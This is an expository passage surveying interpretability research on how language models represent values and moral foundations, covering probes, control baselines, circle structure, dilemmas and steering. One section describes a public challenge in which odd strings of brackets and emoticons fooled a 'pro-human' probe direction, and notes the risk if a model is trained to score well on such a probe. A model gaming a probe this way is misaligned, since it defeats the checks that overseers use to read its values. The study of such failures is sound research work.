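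In Llama-3.1, probe accuracy rose quickly over the early layers, peaked in the middle and declined slightly towards the end. The English probe was most accurate at layer 17, at 65.6%, and the Chinese probe reached about 63% at layers 15 to 17. Random guessing would give 10%. Sanctity was the easiest foundation to recognise, and the probe often confused authority with loyalty.

To compare the languages, Hu and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each category in each language and tested it on the other language. They report the difference between the two directions of transfer:

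*δ* = accuracy(English → Chinese) − accuracy(Chinese → English)

For care, *δ* was about −0.28, so the Chinese probe worked much better on English than the English probe did on Chinese. For the virtue side of sanctity, *δ* was about 0.30, so the English probe transferred better. The vice side of sanctity transferred well in both directions, while the vice side of fairness transferred poorly in both.

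A gap of 0.30 in accuracy could mean 95% against 65%, or 80% against 50%, and 50% is no better than guessing if half the test sentences belong to the category. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap for care to the broad Confucian idea of *ren*, or benevolence. The way the dictionaries sort phrases could be a simpler explanation for some of the mismatches. The Chinese one lists a phrase for incorruptible officials under loyalty, whereas an English reader would probably put it under fairness. A probe can therefore fail on such sentences even if the model understands them perfectly.

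A probe that transfers across languages cannot depend on particular English words, spelling or grammar. But a multilingual model may have similar activations for "compassion" and its Chinese translation. Since the instructions required each dictionary word to appear in the sentence written for it, a probe could recognise the word in either language and ignore the rest of the sentence. Translation also preserves emotion and setting, such as a temple, so a probe could rely on those instead. Transfer is therefore good evidence that the probe detects some kind of meaning, but much weaker evidence that it detects the moral foundation.

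### Why high accuracy can come cheaply

Three points on a sheet of paper that don't lie on one line can be red or blue in any combination, and a straight line will always separate the colours. With four points this can fail, for instance when opposite corners of a square share a colour. In a space of *D* dimensions, the corresponding limit is *D* + 1 points. A probe has *D* weights and one constant, so for that many points in general position it can solve every equation of the form

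*w · x*ᵢ + *k* = *y*ᵢ

whatever labels *y*ᵢ somebody has chosen.

Studies of values usually stay far below this limit. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained one probe for each of six moral foundations, the original five plus liberty. Each probe had 2,049 parameters and was trained on 64 sentences. It could have fitted those sentences perfectly even if their labels had been random, so its accuracy on them is uninformative.

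Accuracy on held-out texts is informative but imprecise, because each foundation had only eight test pairs. One wrong answer out of sixteen sentences changes the accuracy by more than six percentage points. The probe's direction can be unreliable even when accuracy is good, because many different directions can separate so few points. Reblitz-Richardson therefore drew 200 samples from the training pairs, with replacement, refitted the probe to each, and checked how closely the new directions agreed with the original. This check matters most for comparing the angles between value directions.

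A linear probe can succeed even on new inputs simply because the activations have many dimensions. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from the mathematical result that a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying property of an input from enough random features. These are quantities that a network computes from the input with random weights. In their simulation, the inputs depended on two hidden coordinates, and a probe recovered both almost perfectly from about a hundred random features.

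They propose further tests and apply them to image models. One measures how much of the activation the property can predict, instead of how well the activation predicts the property. In the simulation, the coordinates accounted for about 20% of the variation in random features, but for nearly all of it in a suitably trained network. A language model must also represent grammar and topic, so fairness could account for a tiny share of its activations and still be a real representation. In another test, which carries over to values more easily, they train the probe on pictures in one visual style and test it on pictures in another, much as Hu and colleagues switch languages.

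### Baselines, random labels and untrained networks

The simplest baseline for a probe is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values that models express, includes a probe on Google's Gemma-2 with an accuracy of 96.7%. The most common label covered 90% of the 60 items, so the probe got only four more right than always giving that label would. Another probe on the same model had a lower accuracy, 93.3%, but its result is more impressive because its baseline was only 63.3%.

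A probe may also do part of the work itself, by memorising labels instead of reading them from the model. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on random labels. Their real task was to mark each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random and kept it fixed, so that "cat" might have label 17 wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this only by memorising which word has which label. They call the gap between the two results selectivity:

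selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on the real labels, but the small network memorises so well that its 97.3% accuracy is hardly evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but clearly more selective on the second, where words were harder to memorise.

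The method works because the test sentences contain the same words as the training sentences. For a dataset like that of Hu and colleagues, researchers could give each dictionary word a random category and test the probe on new sentences with the same words. The probe's accuracy would show how well it can do by recognising the word alone. The control would be uninformative if researchers gave each moral story its own random label, because no probe could predict the labels of new stories.

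Low selectivity may partly reflect a good representation, because activations that identify each word clearly make random labels easier to memorise. Hewitt and Liang assume that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that this success dropped substantially when researchers replaced the trained model with a random one.

Untrained networks offer a more direct comparison. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found areas that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had deliberately left out a statistical correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar exercise with a version of BERT whose weights were all random. A simple probe on its activations could still tell positive from negative film reviews better than chance. Even in a random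 network, the same word produces much the same activations each time, so a probe can pick up words such as "awful" and "superb". The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the model.

Moral probes are much more accurate on a trained model than on an untrained one. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, tested this on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model whose developers publish copies saved during training. The probe had to distinguish sentences like "She betrayed the woman" from sentences like "She greeted the woman". Its average accuracy was about 59% before the model was trained and about 94% after 4,000 training steps. The model had clearly learned something that helps separate the sentences, but it may have learned little more than which words are moral ones.

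### Keywords, sentiment and length

A classifier based only on which words a sentence contains reaches 86% on the same pairs, so most of the probe's advantage over guessing could come from words like "betrayed". Reblitz-Richardson wrote 200 harder pairs in which the action stays the same and the context determines how it should be judged. In one, someone lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. In another, a man gives his last loaf to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. The pairs came in four types, which varied the motive, the person affected, the consequence or the roles. The probe was trained on three types and tested on the fourth, which shared with them almost none of the words that distinguish the two contexts. It scored 84.8%, compared with 59.8% for the word-only classifier.

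This is strong evidence that the probe doesn't depend on a memorised list of words, but weaker evidence that it isn't detecting whether words are pleasant or unpleasant. A word-based classifier that has never seen "humiliate" can't use the word, but the model's activations may represent it as unpleasant, like "hurt" in the training pairs. The hungry stranger example counts against this explanation, because the kinder act contains the less pleasant word, "hungry". A set in which pleasant words appeared equally often on both sides would be a better test.

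Other studies show how much a classifier can rely on surface features. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) tests sentiment classifiers when the most telling words are missing. The chance that a word-based classifier scored a randomly chosen positive text higher than a randomly chosen negative one fell from 0.845 to 0.702, while for a method based on activations it fell only from 0.966 to 0.944. Activations therefore contain more than keyword information, but a probe may still rely on keywords. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

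Examining the features that feed into a probe can reveal such problems. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a sentiment probe's score back to earlier features in the model. The most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was about equally active for positive and negative texts, so it probably tracked the type of text rather than whether the writer was pleased.

Length is easier to control for. Explanations of why an act is wrong tend to be longer than descriptions of the weather, so a probe can use length to tell them apart. To prevent this, researchers match the lengths of paired texts, as both Hu and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson did, or remove a direction for length. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends comparing a probe with the best classifier built from surface differences, in addition to using random labels. It also describes the opposite mistake, which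 is to conclude from a probe's failure that the model doesn't represent the property. The model may still represent it at another layer or in a form that no single direction captures.

Probe accuracy can also miss differences between models. Reblitz-Richardson took a partly trained copy of OLMo and trained it further on fables, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Probes reached about 75% accuracy on all three versions. But when Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations, the probe broke down soonest in the model trained on the repeated statements. Correcting for the size of the activations removed all but a small part of this difference. Training on repeated moral statements may therefore produce a representation that a probe can read equally well but that is less robust to noise.

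A probe can pass every check on what it reads even when the model hardly uses that information. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines whether 14 models distinguish moral standards from other standards of good and bad. A classifier gave the moral member the higher moral score in about 90% of new matched pairs. It did nearly as well on the output of ten attention heads (units of the attention part of a layer) chosen at random. The information was thus available almost everywhere, but it contributed only a few per cent to the models' judgements of good and bad.

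### A public attempt to fool a probe

In 2026, an independent researcher fitted a "pro-human" direction, froze it and invited the public to push a model along it. The direction came from 135 pairs of responses on fifteen themes, including empathy, privacy and accountability. In each pair, one response showed more concern for people than the other. The researcher ran the responses through OLMo-3-32B, a base model, fitted a logistic regression to the last token's activations, and subtracted directions for length and sentiment.

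The probe was careful by the usual standards, and further controls addressed other explanations. The direction was almost unrelated to separate measures of sentiment and length, and only weakly related to the difference between acting and staying passive. In six extra pairs, each matching a respectful action with an equally forceful cruel one, the respectful action scored higher on the direction every time.

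Visitors then submitted short texts, which the system placed in front of sixteen neutral prompts. A text's score was the average change in

cos(*x*, *d*) = *x · d* / (|*x*||*d*|)

where |*x*| is the length of the vector *x*. This measure depends only on the angle between the activation and the direction, so nobody could win just by making the activations larger.

Some strings of brackets and emoticons nevertheless scored higher than plain requests to be kind. They shifted the activations consistently across all sixteen prompts, although the researcher had first suspected that their effect was random. When the researcher fitted new directions in two Llama models, the strings carried over about as well as ordinary sentences did. The researcher had guessed that they would do worse because they exploited quirks of the original model. Openly contemptuous texts usually carried over, but most of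 the texts with the highest pro-human scores did not.

The controls had used ordinary sentences, but visitors could type anything. A probe can be accurate on the kinds of text its designer expected and still give high scores to texts that have nothing to do with kindness. The held-out test did not reveal this problem, since the direction separated the test pairs perfectly at every layer the researcher tried. The problem matters little for a study of ordinary stories, but it is serious if developers want to train a model to score well on the probe.

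### Reading activations in plain language

Each probe described so far was trained to detect a concept that researchers chose in advance. If a model represented a consideration outside both Schwartz's circle and the moral foundations, there would be no probe for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that turns an activation into a written description without a predefined list of concepts.

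The method uses two networks that start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes a short text about it. A reconstructor receives only that text and produces a new activation *ĥ*. Both first practise on summaries of ordinary passages, and then train together to make *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by

1 − (average of |*h* − *ĥ*|²) / (average of |*h* − *h̄*|²)

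where *h̄* is the average activation. The result is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing that average, and 1 if it is perfect. Their networks reached 0.6 to 0.8, so between a fifth and two fifths of the variation never makes it into the text and back.

Describing activations in words can reveal things nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian before the message contained any plausible hint of it. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. A probe would have helped only if someone had already thought to test for Russian.

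The descriptions also contain made-up details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description included a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They use the descriptions to form hypotheses, which they then check by other means.

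For values, "this is about unfair treatment" is the kind of general theme the method handles best. But the verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so given an activation that represents only a teacher, a high mark and a father on the school board, it might infer that the mark was unfair. Training only loosely discourages additions that don't help the reconstructor. Deleting false claims damaged the reconstruction less than deleting true ones, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

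The wording of a question can add to the problem. Hu and colleagues used a related technique to check their moral directions, inserting activations into the model and asking it for the most relevant "moral keyword or ethical principle". The fairness direction produced "justice", as they had hoped, but so did the authority direction, and the loyalty direction produced respect for autonomy. A model asked for an ethical principle will usually name one, whatever the activation contains. Anthropic's verbaliser receives no such question, so when its description of a story mentions unfairness, the wording of a question is at least not the reason.

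## Whether the relations between value representations match those in human psychology

A probe can detect benevolence in new stories even if the model does not represent benevolence as related to concern for strangers or as conflicting with personal ambition. People who understand a value know which other values it fits or conflicts with. Someone who recognised every story about loyalty, but saw no tension between standing by a friend and reporting that friend's fraud, would not fully understand loyalty.

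Researchers also compare the directions for different values with one another. This is a stricter test than detection, because the probes can all be accurate even if the angles between their directions don't match how the values relate in human psychology. They fit each direction separately, so any pattern in the angles has to come from the model or the example texts.

### From a circle to a table of numbers

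Abootorabi and colleagues, whose study appeared in September 2026, turned Schwartz's circle into a prediction about angles. They placed twenty values at equal distances around the circle, which puts neighbours 360/20 = 18 degrees apart. If *k* is the number of steps between two values, counted the shorter way round, the predicted similarity is

*T* = cos(*k* × 18°)

| Steps apart | Angle | Predicted similarity | Example |
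|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18° | 0.95 | Achievement and power over people |
| 3 | 54° | 0.59 | Stimulation and power over people |
| 5 | 90° | 0 | Hedonism and personal security |
| 8 | 144° | −0.81 | Stimulation and tradition |
| 10 | 180° | −1 | Stimulation and not upsetting others |

Twenty values form 190 pairs, so the theory gives 190 predicted similarities, which fill a table called a similarity matrix. The researchers fill a second table with the cosines between the model's value directions and compare the two. The equal spacing is a simplification, since survey data reproduce the circle only roughly. The main measure is therefore a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs from most to least similar. It is 1 if the order is the same in both tables and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

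Before comparing the twenty directions, Abootorabi and colleagues subtract their average from each one, which has a large effect on the comparison. Each direction comes from contrasting texts that express a value with neutral texts, so all twenty may share a component for "this text appeals to some value", which the subtraction removes. Suppose the direction for achievement were (5, 1) and the one for benevolence (5, −1). Their cosine would be 0.92, so they would look almost identical. If the average direction were (5, 0), subtracting it would leave (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

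A negative cosine in this study therefore means that two values lie on opposite sides of the average of the value representations, not that the model represents benevolence, for example, as the absence of achievement. Survey researchers similarly correct for each person's average answer, so the comparison with Schwartz's data is fair in this respect.

### How closely value directions follow the circle

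The study used 26,428 questions, each with one answer that expresses a particular value and one that is neutral. Most came from a collection of 9,324 arguments about politics, religion and other subjects, which people had labelled with the values they express. The rest came from psychological questionnaires. Language models wrote most of the neutral answers. In a manual check of 100 generated answers, 89 were valid.

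The researchers used seven methods to compute directions from 200 such questions per value. Four, called distribution-driven, start from the difference between the activations for the two kinds of answer. The other three, called behaviour-centric, adjust a vector until adding it to the activations makes the model choose the value-expressing answer. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. The last column shows how many percentage points more often the base model chose the value-expressing answer when steered towards that value.

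| Method | Match with circle, base model | Match with circle, instruction-tuned | Steering gain, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Starting from activations* | | | |
| Sparse autoencoder features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Difference of means (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Rotation towards the value (SphericalSteer) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 |
| Curved path towards the value (ODESteer) | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 |
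| *Starting from answers* | | | |
| Training on preferred answers (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Training on answer probabilities (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |
| Imitating one learning step (COLD-Steer) | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 |
| *No steering: average activations* | 0.22 | 0.13 | – |

Directions taken from activations match the circle moderately. The correlation of 0.51 means that the predicted order accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the measured order (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Directions optimised on answers show no reliable match, although most of them steer this model nearly as well. A likely reason is that many different vectors can change which of two answers the model chooses, and training can produce any of them, whether or not it resembles the model's own representation of the value. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that a direction represents the value.

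On Llama-3.1-8B the two families differ in the same way, with matches of 0.31 to 0.50 for the first and −0.05 to 0.11 for the second. But the two families do not steer equally well on this model. Three of the four activation-based methods gained 18 to 20 points, while all the other methods gained 6 to 8.

Larger models matched the circle better. With the difference of means, the correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 as the Qwen3.5 models grew from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 across three sizes of Google's Gemma-3. General ability doesn't fully explain this, because the much stronger Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.38, while a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached 0.41. Small differences between models may not mean much, because the paper reports 0.37 for the difference of means on Llama-3.1-8B in its comparison of models but 0.50 in its comparison of methods.

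Instruction tuning weakened the match for every method, which suggests that the model learns the circular arrangement by predicting text and that later training partly disrupts it. This finding comes from comparing two versions of a single model.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) provides separate evidence for a human-like arrangement. It examines what the directions for values a model expresses unprompted have in common with the directions for values it expresses on instruction. In the two dimensions along which these shared directions vary most, Schwartz's ten values form clusters that match his four broad groups. The fit for the four groups is 0.6 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect. Four points are fairly easy to fit because the procedure may rotate and rescale them first, but the ten values also matched Schwartz's circle better than random arrangements did.

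### Shared arguments and dependent pairs

Part of the match may come from how people labelled the arguments. They could give one argument several values. An argument for free school meals, for example, can express both benevolence and universalism. The 9,324 arguments produced 25,517 examples, so on average each argument appears under nearly three values. If labellers tend to combine values that are neighbours on the circle, the directions for those values will come from similar or even identical texts.

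For example, suppose each value's direction is the average of 200 difference vectors, all equally long and unrelated to one another. If two values share 60 of these vectors, their directions will have a cosine of about 60/200 = 0.3, even if the model represents neither value.

Abootorabi and colleagues tested for this by preferring arguments with a single label, although only about half of the new examples had one. On Qwen, the best method's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and that of the difference of means fell from 0.46 to 0.32. The correlation for the average activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change in the mix of texts may explain some of the drop. The gap between the two families of methods remained. The best method's correlation was still 0.45 with entirely new examples and 0.44 when another model reworded every question and answer, which rules out particular phrases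 as the main cause of the match.

The published p-values are too small because the calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent observations. The pairs come from only 20 directions, each of which appears in 19 pairs, so an error in the direction for tradition, for example, affects 19 similarities. A p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least this strong if there were no real relation. For the correlation of 0.51, the paper reports a p-value of less than one in a trillion. With 20 independent observations, it would be about 0.02. That figure isn't right either, but the large difference shows that the p-value depends heavily on assuming the pairs are independent.

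A permutation test would not need to assume that the pairs are independent. Researchers would keep the 20 directions and their similarities but shuffle the names, so that the direction for tradition might become "hedonism". They would recompute the correlation after each of many thousands of shuffles, and the p-value would be the share that reached at least 0.51. This p-value would be valid because every shuffle preserves the dependence between pairs. A correlation of 0.51 would very probably remain significant, but values near 0.2, such as that of the older model Falcon-7B, are less likely to. The test couldn't rule out an effect of shared arguments, since shuffling the names would also destroy any pattern those arguments produced.

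### Steering towards one value and measuring the others

If the circle describes how the model uses values, steering the model towards benevolence should also make it choose universalist answers more often and power-seeking answers less often. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each of the twenty values in turn and recorded the change in accuracy on the other nineteen, which gives 380 results per method. Steering towards some values has a strong effect on all the others, and some values are easily affected by steering towards any other. To isolate the effect specific to each pair, they subtracted the average for each steered value and for each measured value.

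They then averaged these effects by distance on the circle and checked whether the averages declined from neighbouring values to opposite ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect decline, the activation-based methods scored 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. The methods trained on answers scored 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama, where steering towards a value tended to help distant values more than neighbouring ones.

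This is better evidence than the angles alone because it concerns what the model does, but the weakness of the labels affects it too. If some test questions for universalism come from arguments that also express benevolence, a method that steers well towards benevolence will do well on them for that reason. The paper's own comparison does not rule this out. Across fourteen combinations of method and model, the main measure of transfer had a correlation of 0.84 with the match to the circle and 0.78 with success on the steered value itself. With only fourteen combinations, that difference is too small to show that the circular arrangement is what matters.

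### Collapse, isolation and integration

In August 2026, Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of six moral foundations and used the probes' directions to examine whether the model separates the foundations at all, and whether it relates them to each other. The study distinguishes three patterns.

| Pattern | Cosines between the directions | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Close to 1 | One detector of moral content under six names |
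| Isolation | Close to 0 | Six detectors with nothing in common |
| Integration | In between, with a structure known from moral psychology | Distinct concepts that the model relates to each other |

In a middle layer of OLMo-2 1B, the directions of the moral probes had an average cosine of 0.26, and every pair was positive. This rules out the possibility that they had collapsed into a single direction. To test whether 0.26 differs meaningfully from what unrelated directions would give, Reblitz-Richardson trained six more probes in the same way on non-moral contrasts: sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. These probes were just as accurate, but their directions had an average cosine of only 0.013.

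The average cosine depends heavily on the choice of neutral texts. Each moral sentence was paired with a matching neutral sentence, which cancels whatever the two share. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with one common pool of neutral sentences, the average cosine was 0.53, twice the moral figure. Studies that compare every value with the same neutral texts can therefore find a strong common component that has nothing to do with values.

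The common component appeared early in training. The average cosine was 0.06 before training and 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then declined slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. A model with 7 billion parameters had similar cosines, from 0.19 to 0.24 depending on the layer.

It is less clear what the component represents. All six directions might share a component for emotion, because sentences about cruelty, betrayal and oppression are upsetting and the neutral sentences paired with them are not. A set of emotional but non-moral contrasts would test this, and Reblitz-Richardson names it as the missing control. The six non-moral concepts include sentiment, but that doesn't help much, because one emotional concept can't share emotion with tense or number. The overlap might also arise because the six foundations all belong to one category, whereas formality, tense and topic do not. Directions for six sports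 or six kinds of weather might have something in common too.

The definition of integration also requires a structure known from moral psychology, and Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of one. If the model followed Moral Foundations Theory, cosine similarities would be higher within the individualizing group, which here includes liberty, and within the binding group than between the two. At most layers the difference was close to zero, and care, an individualizing foundation, was most often grouped with sanctity, a binding one.

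This result is weak evidence against the theory because the test could not have produced a statistically significant result in its favour. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so even if the predicted grouping had fitted best, the p-value would have been 1/10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The actual p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80.

Abootorabi and colleagues did find a small difference in the predicted direction with the six revised foundations. Activation-based directions were more similar within the theory's two groups than across them, by 0.04 to 0.10. The paper reported no p-value, and six foundations would again have been too few for a permutation test. Twenty values can be shuffled in more than a quintillion ways, but groups of two and four foundations allow only fifteen arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/15, or about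 0.07.

Reblitz-Richardson also recomputed the foundation directions in the larger model from short stories that psychologists had written and tested on people. The average cosine between the foundations was again positive. But the old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, whereas directions for different foundations, computed by the same method from the original sentences, had a cosine of 0.41. The new directions were bound to be noisy with just five stories per foundation, but the result suggests that a "care direction" can depend more on the example texts than on care.

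### How dilemmas relate to the values they involve

Values conflict most visibly in dilemmas, so a model that represents how values relate might represent a dilemma in terms of the values at stake. Reblitz-Richardson collected 300 short dilemmas, twenty for each of the fifteen pairs of moral foundations. In one, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. A probe then learned to distinguish each type of dilemma from neutral text.

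The directions for care and authority span a plane, and the question is how much of the dilemma's direction lies in it. If *w* is the dilemma's direction, with length one, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are perpendicular arrows of length one in the plane, that share is

*S* = (*w · e*₁)² + (*w · e*₂)²

*S* is 1 if the model's representation of the dilemma is entirely a mixture of care and authority, and 0 if it is unrelated to both. The average was 0.118 at the layer where each type of dilemma scored highest, compared with 0.044 for the planes of two foundations not involved in the dilemma. The model's representation of a dilemma therefore reflects the values in conflict, but they account for only about 12% of it.

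Dilemmas that shared a foundation also had more similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.273 compared with 0.196 for those that didn't. For this comparison, Reblitz-Richardson used a permutation test, a kind of test that the study of Schwartz's circle lacks. Randomly reassigning the pairs of foundations to the fifteen directions gave a p-value of 0.0001.

The two foundations contributed about equally to the share in the plane. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the model represents the tension itself before any resolution, and attributes much of the remaining 88% to features of conflict such as trade-offs. A difference in writing style is at least as good an explanation for the remainder. The dilemmas are short narratives, while the single-foundation examples are plain statements, and Reblitz-Richardson's own analysis suggests that this difference separates the two sets of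 directions. Each dilemma direction also comes from only sixteen training pairs, and the resulting noise lowers *S* even if the underlying representation is a pure mixture.

### Moral, grammatical and economic goodness

People also distinguish between kinds of goodness. For example, a confession to a terrible crime can be grammatically correct. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models make this distinction. They wrote seventeen sentences about actions ranging from very wrong to very admirable, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Human ratings of the 68 sentences for morality and for grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05.

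In Qwen2.5 7B the correlation was 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. Grammatical errors, however, hardly affected its moral ratings. Moral content also affected grammar ratings in many open models, up to 72 billion parameters, but in none of the closed commercial models.

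Cho and colleagues presented a first version of this finding at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The longer paper adds a test of price ratings, in which each action takes place near an object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings of the object's price correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action and at only about 0.3 with the real price. Some small commercial models, including GPT-5.4 nano, showed the same error to a lesser degree.

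To find out whether the model's moral representation caused the errors, the researchers computed a moral direction *v* of length one from other sentences and changed each activation *a* to

*a*′ = *a* − 2(*a · v*)*v*

The researchers used the factor of 2, which reverses the moral component, because removing the component had no reliable effect. When they reversed it in the middle layers, Qwen's grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation of its price ratings with real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change, but the model's moral ratings became less accurate.

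Cho and colleagues also controlled for emotion, which the study of moral foundations did not. They wrote morally neutral scenes ranging from pleasant (a hot bath on a cold day) to disgusting (a decomposing rat). Pleasantness affected the grammar ratings of only one of the eleven models that had shown the moral effect, so emotion doesn't explain the confusion with grammar. It may well explain part of the confusion with price, since in Qwen2.5 7B pleasantness correlated more strongly with price ratings (0.85) than morality did (0.73).

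The confusion largely disappeared when models had to reason step by step before giving a rating. None of the eleven models then showed the effect for grammar, and only four of nineteen showed it for price. A model can therefore have the information it needs to separate two kinds of goodness and still mix them up when it answers without reasoning first. This means a distorted arrangement of directions may not show up in tests that let models reason before answering.

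### Causal graphs of values

Researchers can also look for relations between values in a model's answers instead of its activations. In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, a questionnaire about seventeen values. Each model answered as 100 invented people with different jobs and personalities, and also without a role. In each of these 101 settings, they strengthened each of 25 sparse autoencoder features in turn, which produced 2,525 sets of answers per model.

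An algorithm then searched these answers for causal links. It first links every pair of values, then deletes the link between any two that are unrelated when others are held constant, and gives the remaining links a direction where the pattern allows. In the resulting graph, an arrow from resilience to achievement, for example, would mean that a change in resilience tends to cause a change in achievement.

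To test the graph, Kang and colleagues changed a value in new roles, with new questions, and counted how often other values also changed. For comparison, they used a graph of common human knowledge about values.

| Model and what changed | Model's own graph: predicted / other values | Comparison graph: predicted / other values |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, new role | 69% / 56% | 51% / 60% |
| Gemma, new feature | 57% / 51% | 43% / 53% |
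| Llama, new role | 57% / 47% | 45% / 50% |
| Llama, new feature | 74% / 46% | 49% / 55% |

The values predicted to change did so more often than the rest when the predictions were based on a model's own graph, but less often in all four cases when they were based on the comparison graph. Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures still differ from those of humans.

The comparison graph was written by GPT-4o rather than derived from human data. GPT-4o was instructed to use Schwartz's theory and common sense and to include as many links as possible. Schwartz's theory covers which values are compatible, not which cause which, and the list of seventeen includes items that are not among his values, such as anxiety disorder and social cynicism. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o's guesses predict these two models badly. To show a difference from people, researchers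 would have to run the same algorithm on people's questionnaire answers.

### Human-like structure or word statistics

The partial match with Schwartz's circle may mean that the model has learned how values support and oppose each other in people's lives. But it may have learned only which values people write about in similar terms, a pattern that happens to resemble the circle.

Several findings favour word statistics as the explanation for these relations. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that vectors for the questionnaire items alone recover Schwartz's dimensions about as well as people's answers do. Psychologists wrote those items to express the theory's values, so much of the structure is already in the wording. The confusion of moral with grammatical goodness also fits this explanation. English uses "good" for deeds,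 sentences and bargains, which Cho and colleagues suggest as one cause of the confusion. In Reblitz-Richardson's data, liberty and authority were among the most similar foundations, with a cosine of 0.32. Liberty concerns resistance to domination and authority concerns respect for hierarchy, but texts about either often mention rulers, orders and obedience.

Opposed values offer the best test between the two explanations. Words with opposite meanings, such as "hot" and "cold", tend to appear in the same contexts, so simple word statistics often make opposites look alike. For this reason, the study of questionnaire items treats negative correlations as the hard part of recovering the circle from text. Abootorabi and colleagues found that opposed values were clearly less similar than closely related ones, and that steering towards a value affected its neighbours and opposites differently. A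 crude count of shared words would not easily produce these findings, and the result with reworded texts is further evidence against that explanation.

A more sophisticated kind of word statistics could still explain the match. Eleven of the 190 pairs are parts of the same original value, such as two forms of self-direction, and their directions could be similar just because their topics are. The researchers compared the value directions with the model's average activations, but not with vectors built from word counts in the same arguments. The model's match of 0.46 with the circle would be unimpressive if word counts reached 0.4, but if they reached only 0.1, the model would have added a good deal.

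The two explanations also overlap, because a model trained only on text has to learn the structure of human values from patterns in what people write. A statistical origin therefore doesn't make the structure fake. The structure should be tested where the values people prioritise together differ from the values they mention together. For example, political arguments often mention wealth and equality together, but control of resources and concern for equality are exactly opposite on the twenty-value circle. If the model's directions for these two values were far apart in texts matched for topic, shared vocabulary could not easily explain the distance, whether or not the circle is the right standard for values in general.

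## Steering: changing activations to see whether behaviour follows

Activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. A probe might detect unfairness almost perfectly in a model whose verdicts would be the same without that information. Value directions could also be neatly arranged without that arrangement affecting the model's behaviour.

Steering tests for use by changing the activation and leaving the text as it is.

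### Adding and removing a direction

If *h* is an activation and *v* is a value direction of length one, steering replaces *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

where *α* is the steering strength. Suppose *h* = (1, 2) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of *h* onto *v*, which is the score a probe would read, is

*v · h* = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

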